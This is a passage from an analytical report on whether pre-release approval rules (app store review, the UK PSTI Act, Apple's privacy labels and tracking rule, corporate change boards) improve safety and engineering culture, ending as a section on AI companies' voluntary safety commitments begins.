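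Strict review before release does not guarantee that harmful apps are removed quickly afterward. *A Large-scale Temporal Measurement of Android Malicious Apps* (2021) used installations on millions of devices to estimate that harmful apps lasted an average of 77 days on Google Play and 34 days on alternative stores. Google may have been slower to act, but apps that pass its checks are also likely to be better disguised, and so harder to find later.

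The most recent figures are less useful for this comparison. Google's scanner identified more than 27 million new malicious apps from outside Google Play in 2025, but Google does not express that number as a share of all the apps people installed from those sources. The 1.75 million apps it kept out of Google Play were blocked for many kinds of policy violation besides malware.

### When one platform changes its gate

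In June 2014, Kickstarter, a website where people raise money for projects, stopped requiring its staff to review every project before launch. The new rules let many creators launch after only an automated check. That summer, a man in Ohio asked for $10 to make potato salad and raised more than $55,000.

The potato salad project was a great success by the most convenient measure, money raised. A better test of whether screening had kept creators careful would compare earlier and later projects by people who had already passed the old review, since the change also let in newcomers.

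Google Play changed in the opposite direction, and researchers disagree about the result. The store had about 2.8 million apps at the end of 2017 and lost almost a third of them during 2018. The European Union's privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), took effect on May 25 of that year. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) tracked 4.1 million apps and attributed the loss to the law, which raised developers' costs and limited what they could earn from personal data. In its survey of 650 German developers, one in seven had removed an app because of the new requirements and costs.

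Kollnig and Binns replied that Google had removed the apps itself. The decline began in late March, when 116,654 apps disappeared in one day, and the store had lost half a million by the end of April. The number of apps then held steady for a month before falling again from May 19. Apple's store, which served the same European users under the same law, had no comparable drop. Google had announced in December 2017 that apps would have to target a recent version of Android, and it was also removing apps without proper privacy policies.

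Janßen and colleagues considered Google's policy changes and concluded that they came too early or too late to explain the exits. Their comparison with Apple covered new apps rather than exits. Quarterly entry fell by about half on both stores, which is hard to explain by a cleanup at Google.

The two sides are partly talking about different things. Kollnig and Binns have the better case on the apps that disappeared, because thousands of independent developers are unlikely to have all quit on the same day in March. The fall in new apps on both stores fits the privacy law better, although the number of new apps had started to decline in 2017 and other changes in the app market could have contributed. Neither paper can show how many apps would have disappeared if only one of the two rules had existed. Google's records of which apps it removed and why could settle much of this.

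### What review costs

The most obvious drawback of review is delay, though on Apple's store it is usually short. Around 2020, Apple reviewed half of all submissions within 24 hours and more than 90% within 48, according to Lin. A delay of that length matters little for a new feature but more for an urgent security fix. Review may also cause delays before submission, which these figures don't include. Comino and colleagues found that developers on iTunes were more likely to release an update after their download growth had weakened, while those on Google Play were not. They suggest that Apple's review led developers to hold back finished updates until they needed them. If so, users waited longer for improvements that were ready.

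Some good apps may never appear. Janßen and colleagues found that the number of new apps reaching 10,000 installations fell nearly as much as the number of new apps overall. Developers are bad at predicting which apps will succeed, so a rule that makes every launch more expensive discourages hits as well as failures. The evidence concerns a privacy law and depends on the researchers' disputed account of its effects, but the same reasoning applies to any gate that is expensive to pass.

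Inconsistent rulings are harder to measure. *Longitudinal Analysis of Android Ad Library Permissions* (2013) checked a sample of apps after Google removed 60,000 apps and found that almost 10% of the sample was gone. Apps containing certain advertising code were much more likely to be removed, but some apps with the same code stayed. Many of the removed apps were back within days, presumably after their developers changed them. Google may have had good reasons for treating similar apps differently, but outsiders could not tell what they were.

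Developers could not always tell why their apps had been rejected or removed. *To remove or not remove Mobile Apps* (2022) describes Google's removal notices as very generic, with no specific directions for fixing the app, and reports that Google gave less guidance on rejections than Apple. Microsoft's console testers, by contrast, list the exact steps that trigger each fault. A developer who gets only a vague notice can learn to avoid the reviewer's attention without learning what was wrong with the app.

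Appeals offer developers limited protection. In 2025 developers appealed 26,305 removals from Apple's store, and Apple restored 423 apps, or 1.6%. Apple says most of the appealed removals were for fraud or illegality. That may well be true, but Apple both made the original decisions and heard the appeals.

The store owner also has money at stake. Apple cited its business rules in 283,820 rejections. Those rules cover fake reviews and exploitative prices, which hurt users, and also how apps take payment, which affects Apple's commission. The published total does not separate the two. Both companies also emphasize the dangers of getting apps elsewhere in their safety reports. Kotzias and colleagues' figures support that warning on average, but the warning also benefits the companies, which earn money when people stay in their stores.

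Governments can use the gate too. Apple removed 2,045 apps in 2025 because governments demanded it, 1,213 of them in Russia.

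## What changes when a guideline becomes enforceable

Two other cases are closer to an experiment than the comparisons between app stores. In the UK, a voluntary security code for internet-connected household devices became law in April 2024, and researchers had been tracking manufacturers since 2018. Apple introduced two privacy rules for iPhone apps within five months of each other. One depended on developers reporting honestly, while the phone's operating system enforced much of the other.

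### From code to law in the UK

The UK government published its Code of Practice for Consumer IoT Security in October 2018. The code covers the "Internet of Things" (IoT), meaning everyday products that connect to a network, such as cameras, doorbells and thermostats. It had thirteen guidelines, and the government asked manufacturers to start with three: stop shipping products with a shared default password, give outsiders a way to report security flaws, and keep software updated.

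These priorities came from actual failures. In 2016 malicious software called Mirai logged in to connected devices by trying common usernames and passwords, and attackers used about 100,000 of those devices to knock Twitter, Netflix and PayPal offline. In another case, security testers found that a brand of children's smartwatch exposed the wearer's location, but could not reach the manufacturer to report it. Both cases appear in *Regulation of consumer connectable product cyber security* (2021), an impact assessment by DCMS, the department then responsible for digital policy. DCMS also found that only three manufacturers had publicly pledged to follow the code. It had already given up on the voluntary approach by early 2020, when it announced plans for a law in its *Government response to the Regulatory proposals for consumer Internet of Things (IoT)* (2020).

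That law is the Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure (PSTI) Act 2022, whose detailed rules took effect on April 29, 2024. It covers only the three priorities, and two of them are narrower in the law than in the code. Under the code, manufacturers were supposed to keep software updated, but the law requires them only to publish the minimum period for which they will provide security updates. The code's guideline to act promptly on reported flaws became a requirement to provide a public contact point and state when someone who reports a flaw will hear back. Both changes make compliance easier to judge, but a company can comply with either requirement and still be slow to fix its products.

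According to the UK government's guidance for businesses, *Regulations*, the duties apply to importers and retailers as well as manufacturers, and a statement of compliance must accompany each product. Manufacturers can write this statement without outside testing. DCMS chose not to require any particular form of assessment, partly to keep costs down, although one respondent to its consultation had asked for "regular, independent checks" on self-certification. In *Cyber security of consumer IoT* (2024), a survey for DSIT, which took over the policy, 25 of 31 manufacturers had prepared or planned a self-declaration, and 16 had used or planned third-party testing.

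The law is therefore binding, but it isn't a release gate, because the Office for Product Safety and Standards (OPSS) can order a company to stop selling a product or recall it only after the product is on the market. OPSS's *consumer connectable product security regulations* says it can prosecute companies that ignore such orders. Fines can reach £10 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, plus up to £20,000 a day if a breach continues. OPSS seems to have used these powers sparingly. Its enforcement lists from April and October 2025 have headings for construction products and product safety but none for connected devices, though it may have settled some cases informally.

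### Did the law speed up adoption?

Anyone can check whether a manufacturer has published a way to report security flaws. The security company Copper Horse has checked this every year since 2018 for makers of popular connected products sold by large retailers around the world. Since 2020 it has also applied a stricter test, based on the UK requirement, that manufacturers pass only if their policy gives some information about response times.

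| Year | Has a way to report flaws | Also gives response times |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2018 | 9.70% | – |
| 2019 | 13.30% | – |
| 2020 | 18.90% | 1.2% |
| 2021 | 21.60% | 6.7% |
| 2022 | 27.11% | 10.24% |
| 2023 | 23.99% | 9.42% |
| 2024 | 35.59% | 21.18% |
| 2025 | 40.53% | 27.70% |

The dip in 2023 came from a change in the sample, so it does not show that voluntary adoption had stalled and the law revived it. Panesar, Neve and Rogers (2023) added 121 manufacturers from a wider range of shops, and only six of them had a policy. Among the manufacturers carried over from 2022, the share with a policy rose to 31.08%. The researchers also missed Dyson's policy in 2023, which made the next year's jump look very slightly bigger.

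Adoption was also rising steadily before the law took effect. The 2022 edition of *The State of Vulnerability Disclosure Policy (VDP) Usage in Global Consumer IoT* (Panesar, Neve and Rogers, 2023) found that adoption had risen by an average of about 4.3 percentage points a year. Extending that trend gave just under 40% for 2025, almost exactly the actual figure.

The law may still have increased adoption. The 2022 projection was for the original sample, while the 2025 result includes the obscure brands added in 2023, which had much lower adoption when they were added. A 2023 projection for the wider sample put adoption in 2025 below 35%, and the actual figure was more than five points higher. The earlier trend also does not show what would have happened without a law, because the government had been consulting on one since May 2019. Some manufacturers that published policies in 2021 or 2022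 may have done so because they expected to need them.

The figures on response times are better evidence. The share of manufacturers passing the narrower test more than doubled in 2024, from 9.42% to 21.18%. A straight line through the 2020 to 2022 figures would also have reached about 24% by 2025, so the percentages alone don't settle the matter. The counts are more revealing:

- From 2021 to 2023, the number of manufacturers with any policy rose by 39, and the number whose policies gave response times rose by 21.
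- From 2023 to 2025, the number with any policy rose by 92, and the number whose policies gave response times rose by 94.

After 2023, almost all the growth was in policies that gave the information UK law requires. The number of manufacturers with a less complete policy stayed almost the same, at 65, 66 and then 63. The UK law is a likelier reason for this change than the Cyber Resilience Act, which the European Union was preparing at the time. That act also requires manufacturers to accept reports of flaws, but Panesar and colleagues noted in 2023 that its text did not spell out timescales.

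Regional differences support the same conclusion, though less clearly. In the 2024 edition, Neve and Rogers found that the share of European manufacturers with a policy rose from 19% to 40% in a year, while the shares in North America and Asia each rose by about nine percentage points. European firms probably sell in Britain more often, but they also had the most reason to prepare for the EU law.

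Together, the figures suggest that the law sped up adoption and changed what companies published. They can't reliably show how many companies are breaking it, because the sample is global and some of these manufacturers may not sell in the UK.

### What the shops stocked

Retailers have their own duties under the Act, which gives them a reason to drop suppliers that don't comply. In 2025, Copper Horse looked at 15 manufacturers of popular connected products at each of three British chains, Currys, John Lewis and Argos, and found that every manufacturer had a reporting policy. In a foreword to *The State of Vulnerability Disclosure Policy Usage in Global Consumer IoT* (Panesar, Neve and colleagues, 2026), John Moor of the IoT Security Foundation called results like these "proof that clear domestic regulation can deliver tangible results".

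Shops in countries without the UK law also improved. The table pools only the shops that Copper Horse sampled in all three years, so the UK row excludes Argos, which Copper Horse added in 2024.

| Shops | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| UK: Amazon UK, Currys, John Lewis | 56% (23 of 41) | 69% (31 of 45) | 87% (39 of 45) |
| EU: five shops | 57% (38 of 67) | 61% (43 of 70) | 77% (58 of 75) |
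| US: Best Buy, Target, Walmart | 38% (22 of 58) | 45% (29 of 64) | 78% (35 of 45) |

In the year the law took effect, the UK shops improved by 13 points, compared with 5 in the EU and 7 in the US. An effective law would produce this pattern, but the UK's extra gain amounts to only three or four manufacturers. By 2025 the US shops had improved the most overall. Part of their gain came from Copper Horse's decision to cap each shop at 15 manufacturers, which cut Walmart's sample from 29. Another part may be a side effect of the UK law, because manufacturers usually publish the policies they write for British customers on websites that anyone can read. The US shops are therefore not a comparison group unaffected by the law.

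Results from samples this small also vary for no obvious reason. In 2022, 12 of 17 manufacturers (71%) at the same three UK shops had a policy. In 2023, only 56% did, even though the law was a year closer. The three perfect scores are therefore encouraging but weak evidence about the law, especially since John Lewis had already scored 9 out of 10 in 2023. Amazon UK, which has many independent sellers, reached only 9 out of 15 in 2025.

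### Compliance on paper

A reporting policy is useful only if people can find it and the company responds. Neve and Rogers found that Casio had no way to report flaws in 2023 but had added a page named after the PSTI Act by 2024. They counted this as an improvement caused by the law. But nobody outside Casio could open the reporting form, because the company had set its permissions incorrectly. Casio still passed the test because it had a policy with response times.

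Citizen published a policy for a smartwatch that covered only the accompanying app and did not authorize testing of anything else. The security company ADT explained on its British blog that manufacturers must provide a public point of contact, but the researchers could not find a reporting policy on ADT's own site, although its parent company had one elsewhere.

By 2025 the researchers saw a broader pattern, which they discussed under the heading "Tick-box Compliance?" Many new adopters did not put their policies where security researchers normally look. Some put them in the legal section of their websites, and the researchers could find others only with a search engine. Panesar and colleagues named the audio company Devialet and the barbecue maker Weber as companies that seemed to have adopted policies because of laws like the PSTI Act. They also looked at response data from HackerOne,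 which handles flaw reports for manufacturers. Weber met HackerOne's recommended response times for 33% of reports, and the fitness company Peloton for 11%. Some hardware flaws take a long time to investigate, but these figures show what happens after a report arrives, which the existence of a policy does not.

Practices that the law leaves optional are a better guide to whether habits have changed. Copper Horse tracks several of them.

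| Practice | Required by UK law? | 2023 | 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Policy with response times | Yes | 9.4% | 27.7% |
| Encryption key for sending reports safely | No | 12.8% | 14.5% |
| Payment for people who report flaws | No | 6.5% | 9.0% |
| Policy at the customary "/security" web address | No | 6.3% | 6.9% |

The required practice almost tripled while the optional ones grew only slightly. There is little sign that better habits spread beyond the legal requirement, and no sign that companies neglected the optional practices to meet it. Each optional practice is also an imperfect measure, because secure web forms are replacing encryption keys and a small manufacturer may be unable to afford payments.

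More encouragingly, among manufacturers with a policy, the share committed to coordinated disclosure rose from 65% in 2023 to 78% in 2025. In coordinated disclosure, the manufacturer and the person who found the flaw work together on a fix and then make the flaw public. Companies have to do more for this than provide a contact address, but the EU law will soon require it, so they may again be preparing for enforcement.

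These figures don't show whether the devices became harder to attack, because Copper Horse reads websites and does not test products. Between October 2019 and January 2021, the consumer group Which? found default passwords in 9.9% of the 253 connected products it assessed. Repeating that assessment on products sold since April 2024 would be better evidence of security than another count of policies.

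Companies' own statements can't fill this gap. In DSIT's survey, shortly before the law took effect, 19 of 33 manufacturers (58%) said they already had a public contact for reporting flaws on all their products. The researchers then searched for public evidence from 70 companies and found it for only about a third. The two groups differed, and fewer than one in ten of the manufacturers DSIT had identified took part in the survey. Some refused because they feared the consequences of admitting a failure. Even so, the difference between 58% and about a third is a reason to be careful with self-declarations. Other researchers have tested such declarations more directly in Apple's app store.

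### Apple's privacy labels

Since December 14, 2020, Apple has required developers to declare what data their apps collect and why. The App Store shows the answers as a "privacy nutrition label" on the app's page. Although Apple reviews every app before publication, Koch, Wessels and colleagues wrote in *Keeping Privacy Labels Honest* (2022) that they knew of nobody who checked whether the labels were true.

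Even the compulsory part took effect gradually. Developers needed a label only when they next submitted an app or an update, so they could put off the requirement by not updating. In November 2021, Koch and colleagues looked up 11,074 apps in the German store and found that 5,404 still had no label.

To test the labels that did exist, the researchers put recognizable false data, such as made-up personal details, on iPhones and ran 1,687 apps without interacting with them. They then compared the data leaving the phone with the data listed on each label. At least 276 apps, or 16%, sent data that was not on their labels. The true number is probably higher, since many apps collect more once someone starts using them.

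In *Goodbye Tracking?*, Kollnig, Shuba and colleagues (2022) examined apps labelled as collecting no data, which made up 22.2% of their sample. Of these apps, 80.2% contained code from at least one tracking company, and 68.6% contacted a tracking company's server as soon as they started. Some of these labels may still have been accurate, because Apple counts data as collected only if someone stores it for longer than the immediate task requires, and researchers watching a phone cannot see whether a server stores the data. Only three of the apps were in the App Store charts, so false labels may be less common among popular apps.

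Many of the developers who filled in false labels may have been mistaken rather than dishonest. App makers routinely add ready-made code for advertising or crash reports, and Kollnig and colleagues say developers often don't know what that code collects. This is hardly reassuring about engineering culture, since the rule was supposed to make developers find out what their apps collect.

### Apple's tracking rule

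Apple's other rule, App Tracking Transparency, took effect in April 2021. Apps must ask permission before tracking someone across other companies' apps and websites. The operating system enforces part of this rule by controlling access to the advertising identifier, a random code that lets advertisers recognize the same phone in different apps. If the user refuses, the app cannot read the identifier. Early estimates of the share of users who refused ranged from 60% to 95%.

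Kollnig and colleagues compared two versions of 1,759 apps from the UK store, one from before the new rules and one the developer had updated since. They ran each version on an iPhone for 30 seconds and recorded what it sent. After some technical failures, they had results for 1,685 apps.

| Measure | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Apps that sent the advertising identifier | 26.0% | 0% |
| Average number of tracking libraries in an app | 3.7 | 3.6 |
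| Average number of tracking domains contacted at first start | 4.0 | 4.7 |
| Apps that sent the phone's model | 60.2% | 74.5% |
| Apps that sent the name of the phone | 2.5% | 4.2% |

The fall to zero is partly a product of the test, because the researchers set the newer phone to refuse all tracking and left the older phone on its default setting, which allowed it. The result shows only that the block on the identifier works when a user refuses tracking. Even so, none of the updated apps got around the block, whereas Koch and colleagues found false labels in about one app in six.

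The rest of the table shows that this success was narrow. Developers left the tracking code in their apps, which kept sending information that companies could combine to recognize a phone (fingerprinting). Not all of this is evidence of evasion. Google had reorganized its analytics services, which probably explains some of the extra connections, and an app may need to know the phone's model for ordinary technical reasons.

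Nine apps had a clear workaround. They sent details about the phone to Umeng, a subsidiary of the Chinese company Alibaba, whose servers returned an identifier that different apps could share. This replaced much of what Apple had blocked. Apple's written policy forbids fingerprinting, but the operating system can't easily prevent it when the calculation happens on someone else's server.

The researchers told Apple about the nine apps in November 2021, and Apple promised to investigate. When they checked again in February 2022, some of the apps were still fetching the identifier. Others had switched to a new address and added another layer of encryption, so the researchers could no longer read what those apps sent. They thought the rule might lead companies to hide their tracking, leaving outsiders knowing less about it than before.

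Apple's requirements were therefore all compulsory, but they were enforced in different ways. A developer could not get the advertising identifier after a user refused, whereas one who broke the rules by fingerprinting or filling in a false label faced consequences only if Apple noticed and acted. The UK law falls in between. Outsiders can see whether a manufacturer has published a contact address, and OPSS can punish one that hasn't, but nobody can tell from a website whether the company reads the reports. Copper Horse measured only what is visible from outside, so it would naturally have found the law at its most effective.

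Apple also defined tracking in a way that excluded some of its own practices. Kollnig and colleagues found that the App Store collected a permanent device identifier that Apple had kept from other developers since 2013. The operating system made the rule hard for other companies to evade, but Apple still decided what counted as a violation.

The study contains a small sign that some developers became more careful. Facebook's code for apps includes settings that limit what the code collects, though few developers use them. Among apps containing that code, the share that delayed sending information about users' activity rose from 6.7% to 12.5%, and the share that switched off collection of the advertising identifier rose from 5.0% to 8.6%. Users can't see these settings, so using them is better evidence of care than a public label is. But a developer who switches off the identifier may do so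 partly to avoid showing users a permission request that most will refuse.

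## How approval rules affect what developers discuss and how they work

Developer forums show what developers care about more directly than a setting in an app's code does, because people there ask each other questions as they work and aren't answering a researcher. If approval rules change engineering culture, developers on a platform with a strict gate should talk differently from developers on a platform without one.

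### What iPhone and Android developers talked about

In *Because Privacy*, Shilton and Greene (2016) studied iPhoneDevSDK, an iPhone developer forum that Apple did not run. In June 2015 they searched it for the word "privacy" and kept 155 threads, dating from 2009 to 2015, that discussed the subject in substance. They later added XDA, a much larger Android forum. Their search there returned 485 threads, and they took every third one to get a sample of similar size.

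Both researchers read all the threads and drew up a list of themes, which grew to 13 codes and 39 subcodes. They then split the threads between them and reviewed each other's coding every week. To find out what prompted privacy discussions, they looked for discussions that overlapped with an ordinary task, such as answering a user's request, and judged whether the task had prompted them.

Discussions on the iPhone forum most often started over getting through Apple's approval, frequently after Apple had rejected someone's app. A small French company complained that Apple had turned down its call recorder while allowing another app with the same feature. An experienced member replied that the developer should have known better, and compared the other app to someone who robs a bank and gets away with it. The complaint had become an argument about whether recording calls was acceptable.

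Privacy threads peaked in 2011. Apple had published its first review guidelines in September 2010, and in most of the 2011 threads, developers were trying to work out what the guidelines meant. The number of threads then fell quickly, and the researchers think this was because newcomers could find old answers on the forum. That is plausible, but it points to a problem with counting threads. A confusing rule produces more of them than a clear one, so some of the 2011 peak was probably just confusion.

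Google had no comparable review at the time, and XDA's members hardly mentioned Google's power to remove apps. They talked about privacy most often when a developer was promoting an app with special privacy features, but also when an app requested access to too much data or a user complained. One user asked why a children's painting app needed the child's location, and the developer removed the unnecessary permissions. Another developer refused to add a list of each user's favorite apps because that would have required tracking which apps people opened.

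### Privacy as whatever Apple requires

In the iPhone threads, Shilton and Greene found 151 statements that justified privacy by appealing to Apple's authority. This was their most common code, but it made up less than 6% of the 2,676 passages they coded. Privacy threads also clustered just before or after developers submitted an app. This is a poor result on the first of the four signs of culture set out earlier, what triggers a safety discussion, because submission prompted the discussion more often than design did.

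Some people on the forum treated Apple's rules as the whole of the matter. When a developer worried that a company's advertising code wanted access to users' address books, the company's representative answered that anything Apple allowed was "pretty safe from violating any privacy concerns". Others held views of their own. One developer refused to use advertising software that needed the address book, and another argued that a privacy policy was worth having "regardless of what Apple says". (The researchers altered posts slightly to protect the people who wrote them, so these quotations aren't exact.)

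In a companion article, *Platform privacies*, the iPhone developers mostly defined privacy as Apple did, as telling users about data collection and getting their consent. The Android developers defined it as defense against people and companies that wanted the data, including Google. In Social Media Collective's *How do mobile devs make privacy work?* (2017), Greene describes Apple's regulation as an "invisible fence" whose position developers worked together to discover, and Android as a "Wild West" where developers and expert users built their own protection.

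Apple's gate seems to have spread a narrow concern for privacy among ordinary developers, while the Android forum XDA attracted enthusiasts who probably would have cared anyway. XDA's members raised doubts without a submission date to prompt them and worried about risks that nobody was checking, which suggests a stronger culture. But many were hobbyists who could modify their phone's operating system, and Greene accepts that average users might be left out of their "digital arms race". In 2015 tests that the two researchers cite, Android apps were also more likely to share personally identifying information (49%, compared with 25% of iPhone apps).

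A study of more typical Android developers supports this reading. In *How Developers Talk About Personal Data*, Li, Louie and colleagues (2020) examined 207 threads from a Reddit forum where 71% of respondents to an informal poll called themselves professional Android developers. The researchers searched for types of personal data, such as location, because searching for "privacy" finds only people who are already thinking about it. Only about 20% of the threads they found also discussed privacy. Developers often described sending data to other companies, but rarely mentioned privacy while working on a particular app. They had active discussions when Android, the app store or a new law imposed a restriction, and often complained that the restriction was a heavy burden and brought them little benefit.

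This is fairly good evidence that outside rules start conversations that would not otherwise happen. But complaints about a rule are weak evidence of a change in culture, and none of these studies followed the same developers before and after a release gate was introduced.

### Leaving compliance to the store

In *Developers Say the Darnedest Things*, Alomar and Egelman (2022) asked developers of children's Android apps how they comply with privacy law. They collected 127 survey responses, 50 from organizations and 77 from individuals, and interviewed 27 people. They also tested the developers' apps to compare what people said with what their software did.

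Sixty-eight percent of the individuals thought regulators were unlikely to investigate them if their apps had privacy problems. They were significantly more concerned about removal from Google Play. The store therefore had more influence over them than the law did, as supporters of gates would predict.

However, many developers left compliance to Google. "I am not liable because Google is checking," one told the researchers. Another described the process as "Once we have a reject from Google Play, we fix it." Among the organizations, 44% said they complied by collecting no data, but 27% of those organizations' apps sent advertising identifiers to other companies when the researchers tested them. One respondent wrote, "We never collect any data from users and we always use Admob for ads." AdMob is Google's advertising service, and its code collects data.

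Many of these developers might have been no more careful without the gate. Only 10% of the organizations got help from legal experts, and 23% of the individuals claimed some familiarity with a privacy law that the researchers had made up. The gate probably added false reassurance, since developers took Google's approval as proof that they were obeying the law. Fewer than 3% of the developers invited to each survey responded, and those who didn't were probably no more careful than those who did.

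Google later tightened its rules for children's apps, banning them from collecting the advertising identifier and limiting them to advertising code from an approved list. *The Effect of Platform Policies on App Privacy Compliance* (Alomar, Reardon and colleagues, 2025) compared 7,377 children's apps tested in 2023 with about 6,000 that other researchers had tested for a 2018 study. The share sending the advertising identifier had fallen from 59% to 8.8%, and the share sending the phone's location from 3% to 0.1%.

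The comparison is imperfect because the earlier study covered only apps enrolled in Google's program for families, and regulators had taken action against some developers in the meantime. Even so, a fall of this size is hard to explain without Google's rules. US law had required parental consent for much of this data collection since 2000, and most apps had apparently ignored it.

The researchers also surveyed 53 developers, and their answers show that the work behind the apps may have changed little. Google requires a "data safety" label, much like Apple's privacy label, and 57% of respondents said their organizations had set aside part of the development process for it, which is a change in routine. But 60% didn't use tools to check what data their apps actually sent before filling in the label. "Sometimes we know the answer, sometimes we choose at random," one developer said, adding that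 they then waited for Google's decision and fixed whatever was wrong.

A newer study of the same label, *Challenges in Android Data Disclosure* (Khedkar, Soliman and Schlichtig, 2026), had broadly similar findings. It surveyed 41 Android developers and analyzed 172 online discussions involving another 642. More than a third of those surveyed did not sort their apps' data into Google's categories, though some of them said their apps collected none. Developers were fairly confident they knew what data their apps collected but much less confident about how to report it, and they worried that Google would reject the app over a mismatch.

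One developer avoided the form as far as possible "just by not collecting any data", even though this made the app worse to use. Users got more privacy because the developer wanted to avoid paperwork. That result might satisfy a regulator, but it doesn't show what the developer would do if the form were no longer required.

### Approval boards inside companies

The strongest evidence against approval rules comes from companies that run large software systems. Many require a change advisory board, a group from outside the team, to approve significant changes before they go live.

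For its *Accelerate State of DevOps* (2019), DORA, a research group now part of Google Cloud, surveyed almost 1,000 people who work in or near software. It sorted teams into four performance levels by how often they release, how long a change takes to go live, how quickly they recover from failures, and what share of their changes fail. Respondents whose organizations required formal approval from an outside board or a senior manager were 2.6 times as likely to be in the lowest group. DORA found no evidence that formal approval was associated with fewer failed changes.

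The figure of 2.6 overstates the case against approval boards. Two of the four measures are about speed, and a board almost inevitably slows releases down, so part of the result follows from how low performers are defined. The lowest group was also only 12% of the sample, or roughly 120 people. Companies with more than 5,000 employees performed worse than smaller ones and tend to have heavier approval processes, so company size could explain some of the association.

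Reverse causation is another problem. The survey took place at one point in time, and DORA says organizations often add approvals after releases go wrong. Teams with unreliable software would then have more approval boards even if every board improved reliability.

The finding on failed changes matters more for safety, but the survey could easily have missed a difference. Respondents estimated their failure rates by choosing a range, and the lowest range was 0–15%. A board that cut failures from 12% to 4% would have left its team in the same range. DORA also recruited people through its own and its sponsors' contacts and asked them to pass the survey on, so the sample leans toward people who already know DevOps, the approach to software delivery that the report promotes.

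The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which had better access to companies' records, published a review in February 2021 of how financial firms had handled technology changes in 2019. Change boards had approved more than 90% of the major changes they reviewed, and some had rejected none, according to HSF Kramer's *FCA publishes technology change management review* (2021). Most firms had said they were confident in their ability to assess risky changes. The law firm Osborne Clarke reports that the FCA's wider findings did not appear to support that confidence, and that boards tended to "rubber-stamp" changes. Simmons & Simmons' *FCA publishes multi-firm review on implementing technology change* gives the regulator's more charitable suggestion that the boards worked like flight control, keeping changes from colliding without judging whether each one was safe.

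A board that approves most changes may still catch most of the bad ones. Pinsent Masons, another law firm, reports that 3.8% of major changes caused an incident, compared with 1.6% of all changes. Suppose a board approves 91 of 100 major changes, and three or four of those cause incidents. The board has caught about 70% of the bad changes if all nine it rejected would have caused incidents too, but none if the nine were harmless. A board that has never rejected anything is harder to defend, unless teams withdraw their weak proposals before the meeting.

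The review also contains evidence in favor of oversight. Firms with longer-standing governance arrangements had higher success rates, according to the legal blog Regulation Tomorrow. This is also a correlation, and better-run firms may simply have adopted such arrangements earlier.

Neither DORA nor the FCA measured whether approval made engineers more or less willing to raise concerns. DORA found that trust and the freedom to speak up predicted better performance, but it treated culture and approval rules as separate influences. Their results are therefore evidence about approval as quality control, and only indirect evidence about culture.

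### Why a costly approval can lead to riskier releases

An approval usually takes some work, such as filling in forms and attending a meeting, however small the change is. This gives a team a reason to save up changes and submit them together.

Take a team that finishes one change every working day. Let *A* be the hours of work per approval, and let *h* be the cost, also in hours, of leaving one finished change unused for a day. If the team releases changes in batches of *n*, each change carries *A/n* hours of approval work and waits an average of (*n* − 1)/2 days. The total cost per change is:

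*A/n* + *h*(*n* − 1)/2

This is lowest when *n* = √(2*A/h*). Suppose a day's delay adds half an hour of work. If approval takes an hour of a colleague's time, the best batch is √(2 × 1/0.5) = 2 changes. If it takes 25 hours of documents and meetings, the best batch is √(2 × 25/0.5) = 10. The table compares the two cases over 20 working days, assuming that 2% of changes contain a fault and that approval catches none of the faults.

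| | One-hour approval | 25-hour approval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Changes in each release | 2 | 10 |
| Releases in 20 days | 10 | 2 |
| Chance that a release contains a fault | 4% | 18% |
| Expected faulty changes in 20 days | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Changes to investigate when a release fails | 2 | 10 |
| Pairs of changes that might have clashed | 1 | 45 |

In this simple model, batching makes each release more likely to fail but leaves the expected number of faults unchanged. Each fault is harder to deal with, though, because the team has ten changes to search through, and if it withdraws the release, users lose nine good changes along with the bad one. An engineer may also have to wait two weeks to learn about a mistake, and may have repeated it by then.

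A board can still be worth having if it catches enough faults. If finding a fault among ten changes takes five times as long as finding one among two, the board must catch 80% of faults to keep total repair time unchanged, and more than that to make up for the hours spent on approval.

There is some evidence that real teams behave this way. Patkar, Ghafari and colleagues (2020), in *Caveats in Eliciting Mobile App Requirements*, surveyed 45 app companies and interviewed ten practitioners. A seven-person Swiss company told them that because of the stores' review processes, "more releases mean more money as they demand more time". Apps also go longer between updates on Apple's store than on Google Play, which is consistent with this behavior. DORA found support in its data for the full sequence, in which more approvals lead to slower, larger releases and then to more failures, though this finding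 has the same weaknesses as its other results.

Most of the financial firms changed their core systems only between once a month and once a quarter, according to Morgan Lewis' *FCA publishes technology change* (2021), and the FCA recommended smaller, more frequent releases. Participants in its workshops blamed the high failure rate of major changes on their complexity and the difficulty of breaking them up. If some changes can't be divided, a lighter approval process won't make them small. The batching argument is also weaker for a product released only once, such as a game on a disc, because the first release is large however easy approval is.

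### When approval is more likely to help

Google's rules for children's apps seem to have worked well, while many change boards seem to have done little. Nobody has tested which differences between them explain this, but four are likely candidates.

Google banned a specific identifier, and anyone with the right tools can check whether an app sends it, while a change board often has to judge whether a change seems safe enough. Clarity also helps inside companies. In DORA's survey, respondents who clearly understood how to get a change approved were 1.8 times as likely to be in the top group. On the iPhone forum, developers spent much of their effort guessing what Apple would approve, and worried that its standards might change or depend on the reviewer. They could have spent some of that effort designing their apps.

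Developers also have to believe that a refusal is possible. Apple rejects nearly a quarter of submissions, and the developers in Alomar and Egelman's study worried about app removal even when they didn't worry about the law. If a review board has never refused a release, engineers have little reason to prepare for its meetings or raise concerns there.

Feedback is most useful while a design is still easy to change. The developers Alomar and colleagues surveyed mostly wanted privacy guidance during development or testing, although 57% also wanted it as part of submission. If a developer first hears about a problem in a rejection notice, the natural response is to fix that problem and resubmit. One iPhone developer suggested asking Apple's reviewers about a doubtful piece of tracking code before testing began, when the discussion could still affect the design.

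The last difference is how well the testers know the system. In its guidance on change approval, DORA warns that people far removed from a change may not understand its implications, and recommends review by a colleague, backed by automated tests. A colleague understands the code but probably works to the same deadline, which makes the review less independent. DORA also recommends identifying high-risk changes early and giving them extra scrutiny. An outside board could then review only those changes, which would keep approval quick for routine work and give the board time to understand the changes it might need to reject.

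## How AI companies have kept their voluntary safety commitments

Like chemical firms under Responsible Care, leading AI companies have made safety promises that senior executives support but that carry no penalty if broken. King and Lenox could use an emissions register to check what chemical firms did, but there is no equivalent for AI companies. Outsiders have mostly had to rely on the companies' own publications, although more evidence from inside the companies came out in 2026.

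### The promises and what they bind anyone to do

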